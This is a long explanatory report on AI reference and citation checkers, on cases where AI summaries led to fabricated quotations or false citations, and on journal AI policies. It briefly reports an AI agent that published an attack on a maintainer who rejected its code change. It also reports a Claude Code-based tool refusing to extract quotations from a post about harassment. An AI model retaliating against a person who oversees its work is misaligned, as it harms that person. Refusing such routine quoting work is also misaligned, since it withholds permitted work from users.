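Every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references, usually because it misread references extracted from PDFs or searched databases that didn't include the work. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, but one odd document couldn't account for so many false alarms.

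In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ran a larger test on 1,119 references, a mix of real papers from AI conferences and altered or invented ones. Twelve language models judged each reference without looking anything up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 16% of the sound ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5% but caught fewer than half of the bad ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91%, mostly because it flagged most references, including 70% of the sound ones. For almost every model, the hardest errors to spot were swapped author lists and titles that differed from the real one by a word or two.

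With up to five database lookups per reference, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the bad references, up from 84%, but it also wrongly flagged 48% of the sound ones, up from 41%. Sonnet's false alarms more than tripled. Both models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although no database covers everything. Kim and colleagues suggest flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or when its details conflict with a record. Their program, which passed only uncertain cases to a language model, caught 99% of the bad references and wrongly flagged about 4% of the sound ones. They treat this as a best case because they built the program alongside the test.

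False alarms were more common for new papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of the sound references to papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because it treated unfamiliar titles as fake. All of these models are now several versions old, and newer ones may do better, but people will still ask them to check references to papers published after their training ended.

### How Liu and colleagues tested the second task

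Checking whether a source supports a sentence requires a list of the ways it can fail to. Liu and colleagues drafted one by having two researchers each distort 20 citing sentences and then compare the results. They refined the list against earlier classifications and looked for a published example of every type of error except a catch-all category. The final list has nine types.

One published paper reported that 32% of patients dropped out before starting treatment, citing a source that gave a combined figure of 23% for early deaths and dropouts. Another cited an article about moth pheromones to support a sentence about electronic devices. Thousands of unrelated studies cite that article because of a fault in the system that turns identifiers into links.

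The test set, VeriCite, contains 1,453 citations, each pairing a citing sentence with the passage meant to support it. Some came from an existing collection of sound and distorted citations, which the researchers sorted into the nine types. For the rest, they took questions and answers about papers on language technology, rewrote each answer as an accurate citing sentence, then distorted it to fit one of the types and wrote down why it was now wrong. When two annotators separately labelled the same 64 distorted citations, they agreed substantially but not completely.

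Eight models then received each sentence with its passage and the definitions, and chose one of ten labels. They were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, two DeepSeek models and four versions of Qwen, an Alibaba model. The table gives their lowest and highest F1 scores when they could reason before answering. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most cases of a type and rarely applies that label wrongly.

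| Label | What is wrong with the citing sentence | Citations | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | The source has nothing that supports the claim | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Correct | Nothing | 504 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Numeric error | It changes a number | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Opposite | It reverses the finding | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Entity error | It changes a name or other specific detail | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
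| Overgeneralisation | It broadens the finding | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Tortured phrase | It swaps a standard term for a strange one | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |
| Partial evidence | The source supports only part of it | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Over-specific | It makes a general finding too narrow | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Other | It fits no other type | 18 | 0.00–0.06 |

The models labelled 72% to 80% of the citations correctly. They were excellent at detecting when a source had nothing to do with a claim, but much weaker at detecting when a claim was somewhat broader or narrower than its source. Overgeneralisation is the fault that Peters and Chin-Yee counted in LLM summaries, and GPT-6.1 Sol had the best score on it, 0.53. Reasoning helped a lot, raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 0.03 to 0.39.

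A model that scores low on one error type may still have detected those errors but labelled them as another type. Liu and colleagues therefore also report how accurately the models separated correct citations from incorrect ones of any type, with accuracies of 95% to 98%. These accuracies and the scores in the table can't both be right. Merging the nine error types into one doesn't change which citations a model labelled correct, so the score for "correct" should stay between 0.78 and 0.86, which implies an accuracy between 80% and 91%. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the lower range is safer to rely on.

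Qwen-3.6-Plus wrongly passed a citing sentence that said "device learning" instead of "machine learning", treating the phrase as a typo. Another citing sentence gave a difference as 300 when the source implied 278. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated the 278 but accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation. Many human readers would accept it too, but a strict checker would not, so part of the models' error rate reflects a choice about how much rounding to allow.

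The test was also easier than real checking. The models received the relevant passage, so they didn't have to find it in a paper. And the researchers had made most of the errors on purpose, often by changing one detail, whereas an author who misremembers a paper can be vaguely wrong about several things at once.

### Checking real papers

Software is much worse at catching errors in real citations than in simple test claims. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two collections. In SciFact, which pairs single, tidy claims with abstracts, the larger models scored between 0.80 and 0.86 at spotting claims that the abstract contradicted. The other collection held 222 citations from real articles, which people had already checked. On these, no LLM scored above 0.25 at spotting misquoted sources,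 whatever prompt or extra training the researchers used. SciBERT, a smaller model trained on scientific text, did best with 0.29.

One small LLM, Qwen-2.5-7B, approved 87% of the SciFact claims, apparently because it was matching topics. For example, it accepted a claim about vitamin B12 deficiency although the abstract never mentioned vitamin B12. Further training largely fixed this on SciFact, but not on the real citations. Supplying more text didn't always help either, since one of the larger models did worse with the whole paper than with the abstract and ten selected sentences. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher. The gap between tidy claims and real ones is still a good reason to distrust a score based on tidy claims alone.

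A checker for whole manuscripts also has to obtain the sources. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a program that extracts each citing sentence, checks the reference against databases, downloads the cited paper if a free copy exists, finds the relevant passage and gives a verdict. It obtained the full text of 58% of 992 references from 23 papers, with a rate of 86% in computer science and physics but only 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the papers it couldn't get had no free copy anywhere. In some paywalled cases, the program read only the first pages and reported that the source didn't support the claim, when it should have reported that it couldn't read the source.

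The program found the right evidence for 98% of claims when it searched abstracts, but for 68% when it searched full papers. On 100 real biomedical citations, its verdicts were right about 72% of the time when Mocan and colleagues supplied the passage, and about 62% when the program had to find it.

On eight complete manuscripts, the program agreed with a human checker on 71% of verdicts and took about 11 minutes per paper. When they disagreed, the program was usually too strict, and it marked 25 of 118 sound claims as only partly supported. One person did the checking, and most of the citations were sound, so this test gives little evidence of how many bad citations the program would catch.

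To test how well AI reviewers catch mistakes, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. These included 45 citation errors in each field, ranging from a slightly wrong value to a reversed conclusion. Their own reviewing program, Skepthical, always opens the cited papers. In astrophysics it caught 47% of the citation errors, and none of the other 11 AI reviewers caught more than 27%. One of these, Claude Code, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, according to the logs.

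In machine learning, Skepthical lost its lead. It caught 53% of the planted errors, while Claude Code and two models that couldn't open any sources caught 58% to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models knew that field's literature well enough to judge many claims from memory. If so, a checker that can't open sources may look reliable on famous papers but fail on obscure ones, where authors most need help.

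### What a flag is worth

These tests contain a far higher share of bad references than a journal would see, so a flagged reference is less likely to be wrong at a journal than in the tests. Suppose a publisher runs a checker on 40,000 references, 1% of them wrong. The checker catches 90% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, which is better than any independent tool described above.

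The checker flags 360 of the 400 wrong references. It also flags 2% of the 39,600 sound references, or 792. The editor receives 1,152 flags, of which 360 (31%) are correct. The checker is right about 98% of the references, but most of its flags are false alarms because sound references outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1.

Changing the assumptions changes the result a great deal:

| Share of references that are wrong | What the checker does | Real flags | False flags | Flags that are real |
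|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 360 | 792 | 31% |
| 0.27% (Zhao and colleagues' estimate of fabricated references in PubMed Central) | The same | 97 | 798 | 11% |
| 8% (the rate of major quotation errors before AI) | The same | 2,880 | 736 | 80% |
| 1% | Catches 92%, wrongly flags 16%, like Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the test by Kim and colleagues | 366 | 6,376 | 5% |

In the third row, checking for support looks more promising than checking for existence, because misquoted sources are much more common than invented ones. But no current support checker has a false-alarm rate near 2%. RefVerifier wrongly flagged 21% of the sound claims in its manuscripts. At that rate, only 27% of the flags in the third row would be real errors, even if the program caught 90% of the errors.

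For an editor, a flag is a reason to check the reference, but it is far from proof of misconduct. A checker that wrongly flags 2% of sound references has a 55% chance of flagging at least one in a paper with 40 of them. A journal that automatically rejected flagged papers would turn away more than half of the careful authors who submitted papers like this. Kim and colleagues similarly point out that a flag is an accusation against a named person.

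The checker is still useful. If a person needs ten minutes to examine a reference, the 1,152 flagged references would take 192 hours, while all 40,000 would take more than 6,600. An editor can cut the time further by asking the author for the passage that supports each flagged citation. However, 40 of the 38,848 unflagged references are wrong, so a paper with no flags can still contain a wrong citation.

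### Judging by impression

A reader without a checker may judge a summary by whether it seems trustworthy. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested what such impressions depend on. They chose 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT and prepared three versions of each abstract: the original, the original edited by a language model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Their 69 readers knew the field, and most had a doctorate or were working towards one.

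About half of the readers had to guess who had written each abstract. They were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), compared with the 33% expected from pure guessing. Of the 33 cases where the model had written the whole abstract, they recognised this in 3 and credited a human author in 20. One reader praised a model's abstract as the work of "a well educated researcher". Others suspected a model because an abstract used complicated phrases or lacked numbers, but they were often wrong.

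Readers also compared the three versions side by side and chose a favourite. Overall, they picked the edited abstract 45% of the time and each of the others a little over a quarter of the time. That preference came from the readers who knew which version was which, who picked the edited one 55% of the time. The readers who didn't know showed no significant preference. Those who knew how the abstracts had been produced also trusted the edited ones more, giving them an average of 0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.28 from those who didn't know.

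Akpinar and colleagues found that readers' trust changed with a label, which has no effect on whether an abstract matches its paper. The readers also relied on flow, clear structure and the presence of numbers, and a model can supply all three while changing "lowered" to "lowers" or inventing a 9% fall in strokes. The researchers did not check whether any version was accurate, so the study can't show that readers preferred wrong summaries. The study used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Later models write more smoothly, so style is probably an even poorer guide to accuracy now.

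### From a summary to a citation

An author who starts from a summary can avoid most of these errors by using it only to find the paper. The check then has five steps:

1. Open the paper, in full if possible, and make sure that it is the one in the reference.
2. Find the passage that the claim should come from. Searching for a number or an unusual term is quick, but read the paragraphs around it, and the discussion section, where researchers often put their caveats.
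3. Compare the claim with the passage on three points: who or what the researchers studied, how large the result was, and how firmly they stated it.
4. Check for a retraction or correction on the journal's page for the article, and search for the title in Retraction Watch's database. Chatbots are a poor substitute, since the models that Thelwall tested missed most retractions.
5. Put the summary away and write the claim from the passage.

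One of the real errors that Liu and colleagues collected shows why the third step matters. In a published paper, the researchers explained that they had run three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies". Someone working from a summary could easily make the same mistake, and the reference would pass a lookup because the cited work exists and is about how many focus groups researchers use.

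The passage describes a review of 220 published papers from 117 journals that used focus groups. The number of groups per study ranged from 1 to 96, with a median of 5 and an average of 8.4, so three is below what was typical. The third point is decisive because the reviewers described what other researchers had done and recommended nothing. They later examined 205 articles that cited their review and found that about half had wrongly treated its description as a recommendation.

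If the fourth step turns up no retraction, the author can write the sentence again from the passage:

> We conducted three focus groups. In a review of 220 published papers, the number of groups ranged from 1 to 96, with a median of 5.

The new sentence no longer justifies the choice of three. The author has to give another reason for it or run more groups.

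## What happened when AI-assisted articles misdescribed a researcher's work?

When someone whose words or work were misrepresented complains in public and the author answers, the dispute sometimes shows how the mistake got into print and what the author did about it. Audits that count fabricated references can't show this. One of the best-documented disputes involves a journalist who trusted AI summaries and wrote from them.

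### Quotations that nobody had said

In early March 2026, a Dutch freelance journalist named Menno van den Bos contacted *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) and its partner, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, about a write-up of their special issue, Journalism 2050. The write-up seemed to contain AI-generated errors. Its writer was Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor in chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC who had also headed the publisher Mediahuis in Ireland. Mediahuis had since made him its "Journalism and Society fellow", and he described part of the job as "exploring the responsible use of AI in newsrooms".

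CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) is by one of the people Vandermeersch misquoted. He had attributed quotations to eight commentators, academics and journalists, and falsely presented them as coming from the Journalism 2050 issue. The writer cohosts the issue's podcast but had not said the quoted words there or, as far as the writer could tell, anywhere else. A search for "immersive knowledge", a phrase from the quotation, led only to a speech by another person, who had quoted the writer on a different subject. Van den Bos couldn't find the other quotations anywhere either. He went through Vandermeersch's newsletter and found fabricated quotations in 15 of its 53 posts.

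Vandermeersch apologised. He said that he had summarised reports with AI tools and worked from the summaries, "trusting they were accurate". Mediahuis suspended him. His account of the mistake differs from the one in CJR:

| Question | Vandermeersch's answer | The answer in CJR |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the words come from? | From AI summaries, and in some cases from his own interpretation of what people had said | The people quoted had not said them in the issue, and van den Bos found no other source |
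| What was the mistake? | He should have presented the words as paraphrases | There was nothing to paraphrase, because the statements did not exist |
| Who is to blame? | He "fell into the trap of hallucinations", and was careless and wrong | Blaming a chatbot provides little accountability |

The quotations have been proved false, and Vandermeersch admits that he relied on AI summaries without checking them. It is less clear how much the software invented. His apology mixes two explanations that don't fit together well. One is that the AI tool made up the statements, in which case calling them paraphrases would not have made them true. The other is that he was interpreting things people had really said, in which case he presented his own reading as their words, and the tool didn't have to invent anything. Both may have happened in different posts. Only the summaries he worked from could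 settle this, and van den Bos's count doesn't separate the two, because it covers quotations that were "AI-generated, or otherwise fabricated".

A summary might have contained an invented sentence already in quotation marks, or Vandermeersch might have added the marks. Either way, the model could not have published the quotation by itself, and he would have found the problem by searching the issue for the speaker's name.

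Fintan O'Toole, a columnist at *The Irish Times*, concluded more broadly that this type of journalism has no effective "responsible use of AI". He also suspected that Vandermeersch's interest in AI came from a newspaper executive's wish to cut jobs and raise profits. The case doesn't establish either point. Vandermeersch relied on summaries he hadn't checked, so his experience can't show what happens when a journalist uses AI to find a passage and then reads it. O'Toole himself called his claim about motive a suspicion.

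### A paraphrase in quotation marks

A few weeks earlier, the technology site Ars Technica published invented quotations from Scott Shambaugh, although its reporter had access to the original text. Shambaugh had rejected a code change proposed by an AI agent, which then published an attack on him. Ars Technica covered the incident on 13 February 2026, and Shambaugh realised that he had never said the words it quoted.

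Slashdot's *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes* reproduces the explanation that Ars Technica's senior AI reporter, one of the article's two authors, posted on social media. The reporter had tried to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog post for an outline, using an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The tool refused, and the reporter thought this was because the post described harassment. To find out why, the reporter pasted the text into ChatGPT and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which went into the outline notes as a quotation and then into the draft. The reporter never compared it with the blog post, and mentioned having been ill with Covid, with a fever and little sleep.

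Ars Technica withdrew the article, and its editor in chief, Ken Fisher, called the episode "a serious failure of our standards" in a note quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Fisher added that a review of recent work had found no other problems and that the site's written policy already forbade publishing AI-generated material unless it was labelled and used for demonstration. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* points out that Fisher did not explain how the quotations got through, although several parts of the reporting process must have failed. The details come from the reporter, and nobody else has confirmed them.

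A Slashdot commenter defended the article, arguing that "fake" was misleading because ChatGPT had summarised Shambaugh accurately. One of the disputed sentences warned that false material about a person "can become part of a persistent public record", which the commenter considered a fair summary of the blog post. The summary may be fair, but the defence would work only if the sentence had begun "Shambaugh argued that" and had no quotation marks.

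The Ars Technica error was still milder than Vandermeersch's, since the blog post existed and may well have contained the idea. The reporter could also have prevented it easily by searching that one post for each phrase.

### Invented works under real names

Academic journals have faced a different kind of false attribution, in which an author cites articles that the named scholars never wrote. In March 2026, a reader emailed *Disability Studies Quarterly* to say that an article in its latest issue, published two weeks before, cited them for work they had not written. The journal's editors, Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch (2026), report in *Editors' Introduction* that they confirmed the complaint, audited all 117 footnotes and found five more citations that appeared to be AI inventions.

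The article's history showed that all six references were added after the first round of peer review. The author confirmed using AI to generate a list of references to bolster the article's citations. The evidence about the cause is stronger here than in most such cases because the author's admission matches the dates when the references were added.

It also shows a gap in the usual procedure. The first reviewers could not have caught references added after their review. Reviewers often ask for more engagement with earlier work, and an author who responds by adding a batch of citations may assume that nobody will look at them closely. If a copy editor had looked up 13 of the final version's 117 footnotes, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the six false ones would have been slightly better than even. With 20 footnotes, it would have been about two in three.

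The editors retracted the article and wrote to the six scholars it had falsely cited. *Above and beyond* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that one of them, Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, received an email on 31 March explaining the false citation and the retraction, with an apology. Richardson, who had seen invented citations in students' work, praised the editor for taking the extra step and suspected that "most hallucinated citations are never discovered".

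Her own case supports that. She learned of the citation from a letter, after another scholar noticed a similar one and the editors checked the rest. She might never have known otherwise, because an invented article does little visible damage to the person named as its author, and academics don't routinely read every new paper that cites them.

The journal will now require a link with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) for every citation that has one. This will make checking easier only if someone compares the linked page with the reference, since a working link can lead to the wrong paper.

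### When nobody admits to using AI

The commentary "Panem, Corticoids and Circenses" is a weaker example of an AI error, though the complaint against it was at least as serious. Its author, Alexis Demas, argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in August 2025 that the Enhanced Games, a sports competition that allows performance-enhancing drugs, would harm health and redefine athletic excellence for the worse. In March 2026, the rival journal *Bioethics* published a critique by Ognjen Arandjelović.

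Gibson (2026), in *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy*, describes two kinds of criticism Arandjelović made of the commentary. He thought it was poorly reasoned, exaggerated, and inconsistent about risk and personal choice, which is ordinary academic disagreement. He also reported fabricated citations and real ones that did not support the commentary's claims, and took these as clear signs of AI involvement.

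The *Journal of Medical Ethics* later retracted the commentary. *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals*, published on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, attributes the retraction to the critique and describes the invented references as "seemingly the result of unacknowledged AI use". Gibson reports no admission or explanation from Demas, so the use of AI is an inference from the errors.

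AI use is a reasonable inference from the invented references, but they aren't proof of it, since a few such references were in circulation before ChatGPT. The unsupported citations are even weaker evidence, because authors often made that mistake before chatbots. The cause makes no difference to a reader who wants to rely on the commentary, because the references don't support its claims either way. But it matters a great deal to Demas, since a charge of secretly using AI is about conduct as well as accuracy.

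Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*, used the episode to criticise the other journal's publisher in an editorial. He wrote that Wiley, which publishes *Bioethics*, gives its editors a sophisticated automated reference check, and that the commentary would never have reached peer review there. It is plausible that the check would have caught the fabricated references, but not that it would have caught the real works cited for the wrong claims. His claim is also hypothetical, and he edits a competing journal.

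Schuklenk also said that *Bioethics* had recently received at least ten submissions with strong evidence of machine-generated text, many of them with false university affiliations. He suspected that someone was testing the journal's defences. Such crude papers are easy to reject, but the commentary was harder to catch because its argument was familiar. Gibson notes that nothing seemed wrong for months.

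### Errors attached to the paper itself

A publisher can also misdescribe a study on the page where readers find it. Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student in chemistry, published her first paper as lead author in the *Journal of Environmental Radioactivity* in September 2024. Her team had studied radioactive particles left by British atomic tests in the 1950s in the Montebello Islands, off Western Australia. They collected 11 seabed samples from three locations, split ten of them into 50 smaller batches and measured the plutonium in each. They analysed the last sample, from a bay well away from the test sites, as a comparison, which brought the total to 51 measurements.

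The following March, she discovered that Elsevier, the journal's publisher, had added AI-generated questions and answers just below the abstract. One answer gave the number of measurements as three. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) reports that the software had apparently confused her method with that of earlier research she had cited.

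Anyone who believed the answer would have had good reason to ignore the paper. Williams-Hoffman said that three measurements could not support her conclusions and that if a paper in her field had analysed only three samples, "I would toss it". Tests of summaries usually find overstatement, but this error made a sound study look worthless, at the age when a paper is most likely to find readers.

Elsevier defended the questions and answers as a short trial, run "with human oversight", and said it had labelled them as AI-generated and provided links for readers to verify them. These measures would not have helped much. Readers had little reason to doubt "three measurements" in a box on the publisher's own page, and anyone who went on to read the methods section wouldn't have needed the box. The oversight also didn't include telling the author, the person most likely to spot the mistake. She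 needed several weeks and many messages to get the figure corrected. Elsevier then deleted the whole section, again without telling her.

A colleague who studies bushfires found similar mistakes in an AI summary of one of his papers and wrote to the journal's editorial department. It never replied, and the summary stayed wrong for as long as it was online. Such summaries are unsigned, so a researcher has no author to complain to. Elsevier has said that its AI tools could halve the time researchers spend searching the literature, but readers save that time only if they don't have to check the answers.

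*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an error that appeared only in a chat. In April, Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack, and the summary included a finding that poetry improves memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops on environmental change with two community groups, one for people living with mental health needs in Manchester and one for asylum seekers and refugees in Bristol, and had analysed the poems. They did not study memory, and their paper contains no such percentage. The summary also gave the wrong year of publication.

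Illingworth thinks he would not have noticed the error if the paper had been someone else's, because a precise figure makes a sentence "feel checked". One example can't show how often this happens, and nobody published the false claim. But someone could have, since a writer looking for evidence that poetry is good for people would have found the 27% figure useful.

### Accusing sound papers of errors

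In November 2026, a project hosted on Casey Handmer's website used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for mistakes in astrophysics papers and announced 872 "major errors". It misdescribed other people's research by reporting faults that specialists said weren't there.

*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines how the project reached that total. Greg Durrett is a computer scientist who helped measure smoothing in research agents' reports. The announcement mentioned an audit of about 50,000 papers, but the software had checked most of them only for signs such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and had found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, starting with the 200 most cited. That is about 1.3 major errors per paper, among some of the papers that astrophysicists have used and scrutinised most. Such a high rate suggests either that the field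 is in serious trouble or that the project defined errors very loosely.

Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at entries about papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper on the relation between a galaxy's mass and its content of heavy elements. The paper reported that its simulations matched observations of how this relation changes over time. The AI's objection was that the match depended on mixing different calibrations, which are formulas for working out a galaxy's chemical content from its light.

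Torrey thought the claim that the simulations matched was "perhaps generous" but supported by the evidence, so it was not an error, "let alone a moderate one". He also found the proposed correction barely readable and said it relied on a single calibration, which the field generally avoids because individual calibrations are uncertain. Torrey co-wrote one of the papers that the project listed as criticising the result, so he had no obvious reason to favour it.

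Torrey looked at only a few entries, which don't show how many of the other 800 or more are wrong. Some of the others may be real and useful. But the entries Torrey checked do show that anyone who repeated the total would be accusing named researchers of mistakes based only on a model's output. In this case, a reader without Torrey's knowledge could have compared the entry with the article and still found the objection convincing, so opening the paper was not enough to check it. Durrett complains that a project meant to fix human errors with AI ended up using people's time to fix the AI's errors.

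### The article that Claude mostly wrote

In August 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had largely written. Nobody appears to have complained that it misdescribed their work. The dispute was about whether a journal should publish such an article even if its contents are sound.

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares the work to the way "a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student in some fields". He narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the writing, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. The journal listed Goldstein as the only author, and he disclosed Claude's part in the acknowledgements at the end of the article.

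In his defence, he said that his goal is "to discover new, important truths" and that using AI well leads to more of them (quoted in Linacre, 2026, *Philosophically speaking*). The journal's editor in chief, Jason Brennan, also described the publication as an experiment. In its response to critics, the journal accepted that it was reasonable to ask whether articles like this need more prominent disclosure, and invited arguments that might shape its policy.

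The comparison with a PhD student doesn't entirely help Goldstein. A student who drafted most of a joint paper would normally expect to be named as an author, and a reader who saw only the supervisor's name would be wrong about who wrote it. Here, a reader who stopped before the acknowledgements would have made the same mistake. But the editors knew what they were publishing and Goldstein described his method in public, whereas the *Disability Studies Quarterly* article's author told that journal much less before the false citations came to light.

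On 24 August, eleven days after Goldstein's public account, Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reported the journal's decision to stop accepting such work. It quotes the policy as shared by Seth Lazar, an associate editor. The policy's rationale is that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to share knowledge but few ways to show who can produce it.

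This answers Goldstein without denying his main claim. Claude could help a philosopher find something true and important, and the philosopher could post it online. But if the article appears in a selective journal, hiring committees will treat it as evidence of what the philosopher can do, and it is much weaker evidence if a model did most of the writing. The disagreement is about whether journals exist mainly to publish good ideas or also to certify people's ability. Someone who cares only about the ideas has little reason to support the ban.

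Linacre, who works for the journal-indexing company Cabells, thinks the volume of responses justified publishing the article because it helped the journal work out what an article is for. The journal did reach a clearer policy within weeks, but it could have asked what articles are for without publishing this one. A large reaction shows only that people cared about the answer.

The ban will be easiest to apply to people as open as Goldstein was. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Maximilian Noichl of Utrecht University estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. The figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms one accepts, and assistance can mean far less than Claude did for Goldstein. Still, it suggests that editors already publish a lot of AI-assisted writing and would struggle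 to tell how much the AI contributed to each piece.

A rule about who wrote the sentences also wouldn't prevent the kind of misdescription found in the other cases. The reasoning Lazar shared is about credit. An author could write every word by hand, as Vandermeersch may have done for much of his newsletter, and still take the facts from a bad summary.

### Who noticed, and how long correction took

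| Case | Who noticed | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Vandermeersch's quotations | Van den Bos, a reporter who read the write-up | Suspension within about three weeks of van den Bos's message to CJR |
| Ars Technica | Shambaugh, the person misquoted | Retraction within two days of publication |
| *Disability Studies Quarterly* | A scholar credited with a nonexistent article | Complaint two weeks after publication, retraction by 31 March |
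| Elsevier's questions and answers | Williams-Hoffman, the paper's lead author | Several weeks after her complaint |
| *Journal of Medical Ethics* | Arandjelović, in a published critique | Critique after seven months, retraction by July 2026 |

Editors and publishers found none of these errors before publication. In three of the five cases, the person whose words or work had been misrepresented spotted the problem, and could recognise it without looking anything up. Brune and colleagues say that a reader or peer reviewer flagged every AI case their journal has identified or suspected, including some unpublished submissions.

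The writers mostly stopped checking once they had something that looked like a finished note. Vandermeersch had summaries, the Ars Technica reporter had an outline with quotations in it, and the author at *Disability Studies Quarterly* had a list of references. Each could have gone back to the source then, but nothing in the text suggested they needed to. Ars Technica and *Disability Studies Quarterly* already had rules against publishing AI-generated material, but these did not lead anyone to compare the notes with the originals.

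Errors were corrected fastest when they were easy to prove and someone had clear authority to act. Shambaugh knew what he had written, and an editor in chief could withdraw the article over a weekend. The error about Williams-Hoffman's work was just as easy to prove, since her paper gave the number of measurements, but Elsevier had given her no easy way to correct it. The commentary on the Enhanced Games took longest to correct because its false references were in print for seven months before a critic published an account of them. Arandjelović pointed out that reviewers, editors and readers had all seemingly missed them.

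These cases are also a biased sample, because they include only errors that somebody noticed. Invented quotations and nonexistent articles are easy for the supposed speaker or author to recognise, and hard for anyone to defend. None of the disputes is about an overgeneralisation, although Peters and Chin-Yee found overgeneralisations in a large share of the summaries they tested. A researcher who ran a 12-week trial and sees it cited for "Walking lowers blood pressure" may dislike the sentence, but is unlikely to ask a journal to retract the article.

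## What do journals require of authors who use AI?

Journal editors look for guidance to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers on ethical problems, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which publishes recommendations for medical papers. Both hold that an AI tool cannot be an author and that the human authors are responsible for everything in the paper, including the references.

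This settles who is responsible for a false reference, but not what an author must do to avoid one. A journal can ask authors to disclose that they used AI, to check that each cited work exists, or to read the works they cite. Authors can disclose AI use in a sentence or two, but looking up 40 references might take an hour or two, and reading 40 papers could take weeks.

### Disclosing the use of AI

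The Hastings Center's *Journal Editors Issue Guidance on the Use of AI in Scholarly Publishing* describes a joint statement by editors of seven journals, several of them in bioethics. The editors recommend that authors be open about using AI tools and not list one as an author. They also recommend that reviewers and editors not rely solely on AI to judge a paper, that editors oversee the choice of reviewers, and that a paper's human authors and editors take final responsibility for editing it.

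None of the five mentions references. An author could follow all of them, acknowledge using ChatGPT, and still cite an article that doesn't exist.

The editors also opposed a stricter rule at the journal *Science*, which then barred all text, figures and images produced by AI tools. They thought the ban was "too broad" and perhaps impossible to enforce. Law journals at Cambridge and Oxford university presses have since adopted rules close to the editors' position. Authors there must disclose any use of AI beyond minimal help such as language checking, and they remain responsible for the manuscript.

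The medical journal *PLOS Medicine* published its latest guidance, *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*, on 2 December 2026. Writing for the journal's staff editors, Daniel Routledge outlines recent changes to the publisher's rules on AI in research, writing and peer review. Routledge says the aim is to clarify how authors may use AI in manuscripts and what they should disclose.

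Disclosure does help with accuracy, because editors can use it to decide which reference lists to check first. The author at *Disability Studies Quarterly* who had AI generate a list of references confirmed doing so only after the false ones were in print. But people also enforce disclosure for its own sake. *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Santiago Schnell resigned as provost of Dartmouth College after a faculty investigation found undisclosed AI assistance in some of his academic writing and in an opinion article. The reported finding concerned how he had produced the texts, not whether they were accurate.

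### Whose work is it?

Some journals go further and ask how much of the paper is the author's own. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reproduces the rules of *Ethics*, a leading philosophy journal. *Ethics* requires authors to take full moral and legal responsibility for their assertions, arguments and "the sources that they cite or fail to cite". An author who misses a theory's main critic because an AI search tool didn't list them is therefore responsible for the omission.

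Authors who include AI-generated content must name the tool and explain how they used it. They may also have to trace an idea back to whoever had it first. The editors say that crediting a chatbot for an objection the philosopher John Rawls had already raised is like crediting a colleague who merely passed it on.

Philosophers argued about this rule in the comments. Fritz Allhoff thought it was easy to satisfy, because an author can ask ChatGPT where an objection comes from and then look up the sources. Daniel Weltman doubted that a chatbot can accurately report where its output came from. Weltman is probably right, but Allhoff's procedure can still work. An author who opens the suggested article and finds the objection there can cite it fairly, whether or not that article influenced the chatbot's answer.

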